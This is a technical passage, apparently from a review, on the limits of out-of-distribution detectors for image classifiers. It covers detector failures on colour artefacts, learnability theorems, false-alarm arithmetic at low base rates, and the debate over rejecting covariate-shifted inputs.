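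In the last column, every AUROC is below 50%, so the detectors more often than not rated a picture of a new class as more familiar than a restyled picture of a known one. To check whether this was because the restyled pictures were farther from the training data, Yang and colleagues measured distances with a separate network and compared groups of pictures at similar distances. Energy, ViM and ReAct still detected the restyled pictures more easily than the new classes. This result depends on the separate network measuring changes of style and class on a comparable scale.

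Zooming in on a photograph can make out-of-distribution detectors rate it as less familiar, even when the classifier still labels it correctly. MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all rated a picture of an ostrich as more familiar than at least 99% of ImageNet-OOD. After Yang and colleagues zoomed in on the ostrich, the classifier was still correct and 98% confident. MSP still rated the picture as more familiar than 95% of ImageNet-OOD, but the figure fell to 84% for energy and about 61% for ViM and ReAct.

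Yang and colleagues also ran detectors on untrained networks with random weights. They expected an AUROC of 50%, because such a network has learned nothing about any class. The detectors scored roughly that on ImageNet-OOD, but they flagged heavily blurred pictures and accepted noisy ones. Some of the detectors' response to image damage therefore arises without training. This is not clearly a fault in Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance, because both compare an input with stored features of familiar pictures even when the network is untrained.

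### The invisible gorilla effect

Whether a detector flags an unexpected object can depend on the object's colour. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using pictures without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. They then tested whether detectors flagged pictures with ink or a small colour chart. The AUROC of one detector, Mahalanobis distance, was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles a lesion, than for black ink, which stands out more to a person. The paper's title refers to an experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white shirts often missed someone in a black gorilla suit.

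Of the 40 detectors tested, those based on features lost an average of 7.1 points of AUROC on the skin pictures when the artefact's colour was unlike a lesion's. Those based mainly on the network's output lost 1.5 points. Five methods that change training, including outlier exposure, lost 6.5 points on average, but the loss varied greatly between methods.

A controlled test on chest X-rays suggests that how an added object's brightness affects its detection depends on the features the network has learned. Anthony and colleagues trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts, which look bright in an X-ray, and added small squares to the test pictures. When they used Mahalanobis distance to detect the squares, AUROC was 6.3% lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. After they darkened the hearts in the training pictures and retrained the networks, AUROC was instead 4.3% lower for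 the brightest squares.

Mahalanobis distance may miss artefacts of some colours because it gives less weight to directions in which the training features vary widely. A deviation of 3 adds 36 to the squared distance if the variance is 0.25, but only 1 if the variance is 9. Artefact colours differed mostly in high-variance directions, so these differences added little to the distance. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several detectors. Finding these directions required examples of artefacts, although directions chosen using colour charts also helped with ink.

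Data augmentation was a less reliable remedy. Training with strong random changes of brightness, contrast and saturation narrowed the gap between the two groups of ink colours from about 16 to 10 points for nearest-neighbour distance, but widened it from 6 to 10 points for another feature-based detector. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary familiar pictures by 5.5 points.

### What learning theory rules out

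The failures described so far concern particular detectors. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether any algorithm trained only on familiar data can have a general guarantee. They consider a collection of situations, each with one familiar and one unfamiliar distribution. They call detection learnable if, as the training set grows, an algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error possible with the available classifiers, at a rate that holds for every situation in the collection.

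If the collection includes every possible situation, detection is not learnable, because some familiar and unfamiliar distributions overlap. Suppose all familiar inputs are of type A, while half the unfamiliar inputs are of type A and half of type B. A detector should reject B, but either choice for A causes errors. If a share α of all inputs is unfamiliar, accepting A gives an error rate of α/2 and rejecting it gives 1 − α, so accepting A is better only when α is below two thirds. The training data contain only familiar inputs, so they can't be used to determine α or whether any unfamiliar inputs are of type A.

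Fang and colleagues also prove an impossibility result for the collection of all situations without overlap. It applies when

- the set of available classifiers has finite VC dimension, a measure of how many labellings it can fit;
- for every input, at least one of these classifiers rejects it; and
- there is no limit to the number of different inputs that a classifier can accept.

Networks of a fixed size generally have finite VC dimension. Detection is still difficult because a finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and in some situations the unfamiliar inputs lie in those gaps. Fang, Li and colleagues proved similar results for AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), so choosing a better threshold doesn't avoid the problem.

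For fully connected networks that use MSP or energy, the 2022 paper shows that when in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs don't overlap, detection can be learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but there are about 10^7398 possible CIFAR-sized pictures (3,072 values with 256 levels each). No training set could cover a meaningful share of them, so meeting the condition offers little reassurance in practice.

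Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of learnability by letting the required number of training examples differ between situations, with no common limit. Even then, a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs did not guarantee that detection was learnable. It became learnable under further assumptions, for example if every unfamiliar input is more than a fixed distance τ from every familiar one. The algorithm then accepts any input within τ of a training example, because such an input can't be unfamiliar, and rejects everything else. With few examples it rejects many familiar inputs, but the accepted region grows as examples accumulate.

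This is nearest-neighbour detection with a threshold of τ, so the assumption must hold for the distance the detector uses. Aeroplanes and dogs may be far apart in a suitable feature space, but feature collapse can map them close together. Fang and colleagues conclude that far-OOD detection is learnable under suitable conditions, that near-OOD detection may not be, and that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

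These theorems rule out guarantees over broad collections of situations, but a detector may still work on a particular kind of input. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, and because average cases are easier than the worst ones.

### Real gains and rare inputs

An indirect score can still be useful if it usually differs between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. MSP's AUROC of 79.8% on ImageNet-OOD is well above chance, even though that dataset was built to minimise style differences. Some training methods also substantially improve detection of shifts they were not trained on. LogitNorm, for example, improved near-OOD detection on CIFAR-10 without using any unfamiliar images in training. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection. Their argument is strongest against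 the assumption that these gains will carry over to every unfamiliar input.

Even a real gain may be of limited use when unfamiliar inputs are rare. The table repeats the earlier calculation for 10,000 inputs, 1% of them unfamiliar, but with an FPR95 of 60%, which is slightly better than the average for MSP in Li and colleagues' tests.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 40 | 60 | 100 |
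| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 535 | 9,465 | 10,000 |

The detector catches 40 unfamiliar inputs, misses 60 and raises 495 false alarms. Only about one in 13 flagged inputs is unfamiliar. Unfamiliar inputs make up 0.63% of accepted inputs, compared with 1% without the detector, so an operator who trusts every accepted input is only slightly safer.

Halving FPR95 to 30% would let the detector catch 70 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs, but it would still raise 495 false alarms because the threshold rejects 5% of familiar inputs by design. Even if it caught all 100, five out of six alarms would be false. A lower threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more unfamiliar inputs. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much work it takes to check an alarm and how much harm a miss causes. If 10% of inputs were unfamiliar, the original detector would catch 400 of them and raise 450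 false alarms, so almost half its alarms would be correct.

Covariate shift causes more false alarms. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, set MSP's threshold to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet pictures and found that it flagged 34% of sketches of the same classes. If 1,000 of the 9,900 familiar inputs were sketches flagged at that rate, false alarms would rise from 495 to 785. However, the ResNet-50 classifier in that test labelled only 24% of the sketches correctly, so flagging many of them would have prevented wrong labels.

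### Rejecting what the model gets wrong

Averly and Chao therefore propose judging a detector by whether it rejects the inputs that the classifier would mislabel, so the right decision for the same picture can differ between classifiers. For example, a detector should accept a blurred photo of a dog if the classifier labels it "dog" and reject it if the classifier labels it "cat". It should always reject a photo of an aeroplane given to a cat-and-dog classifier, because neither label is correct.

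The table shows why they consider this necessary. It gives each model's accuracy on shifted pictures of familiar classes and the share of them that MSP accepted. ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because classifiers confidently mislabelled them.

| Pictures | ResNet-50 accuracy | Accepted | CLIP accuracy | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 72.4% | 93.9% | 59.5% | 95.4% |
| Sketches | 24.1% | 65.7% | 35.5% | 78.4% |
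| ImageNet-R | 36.2% | 71.6% | 60.6% | 92.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.0% | 81.5% | 22.8% | 89.5% |

The ResNet-50 mislabels almost two thirds of the pictures in ImageNet-R, so accepting them all would mean using many wrong labels. CLIP labels more than 60% of the same pictures correctly, and those labels would be lost if every picture were rejected. The ImageNet-A result is the most worrying in practice, because the ResNet-50 mislabelled every picture and MSP still accepted over 80% of them.

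MSP was generally the best of the five detectors at catching mislabelled pictures of known classes, but no detector was consistently best on new classes. In Yang and colleagues' tests, MSP was also best at separating correctly labelled ImageNet pictures from both mislabelled ones and ImageNet-OOD, with an AUROC of 86.9%, compared with 84.1% for the largest logit and 81.0% for ASH. The largest logit was slightly better than MSP at detecting new classes only because it gave higher familiarity scores to mislabelled pictures, rather than because it ranked the new classes lower.

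Averly and Chao also report that right labels are easier to separate from wrong ones when the classifier is more accurate on shifted pictures. Their evidence is weaker than it appears because they measure separation with the F1 score, which rises with the share of correct labels. A detector that accepted every label, and so separated nothing, would score 0.39 at 24% accuracy and 0.75 at 61%.

### Severe covariate shift

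Researchers disagree about whether a detector should reject familiar objects under severe covariate shift. Full-spectrum testing requires a detector to accept these objects even when the classifier mislabels them. Others would reject all covariate-shifted inputs, which protects an operator from unpredictable errors but discards correct labels.

Li and colleagues favour tolerating mild shifts, such as noise or a different hospital's scanner. They point out that network designs and augmentation are meant to keep predictions stable under such changes, so using those predictions to detect them works against that aim. Outlier exposure, which can reduce accuracy under covariate shift, makes the conflict worse.

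The skin-lesion results support rejecting at least some covariate-shifted pictures. Ink doesn't change the diagnosis, but purple ink lowered accuracy by 20 points and black ink by 9. Anthony and colleagues conclude that detectors should flag such pictures. However, a drop in average accuracy doesn't show that every inked picture should be rejected. If accuracy fell from 90% to 70%, rejecting them all would discard seven correct labels for every three wrong ones.

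Model-specific rejection is a compromise, but it doesn't suit someone looking only for new classes. The definition also makes networks harder to compare, since each one has its own set of pictures to reject. A correct label on a severely damaged picture may also be partly luck, especially when there are few classes. A classifier that guessed between "malignant" and "benign" could be right about half the time, and this definition would count every picture it guessed correctly as one to accept.
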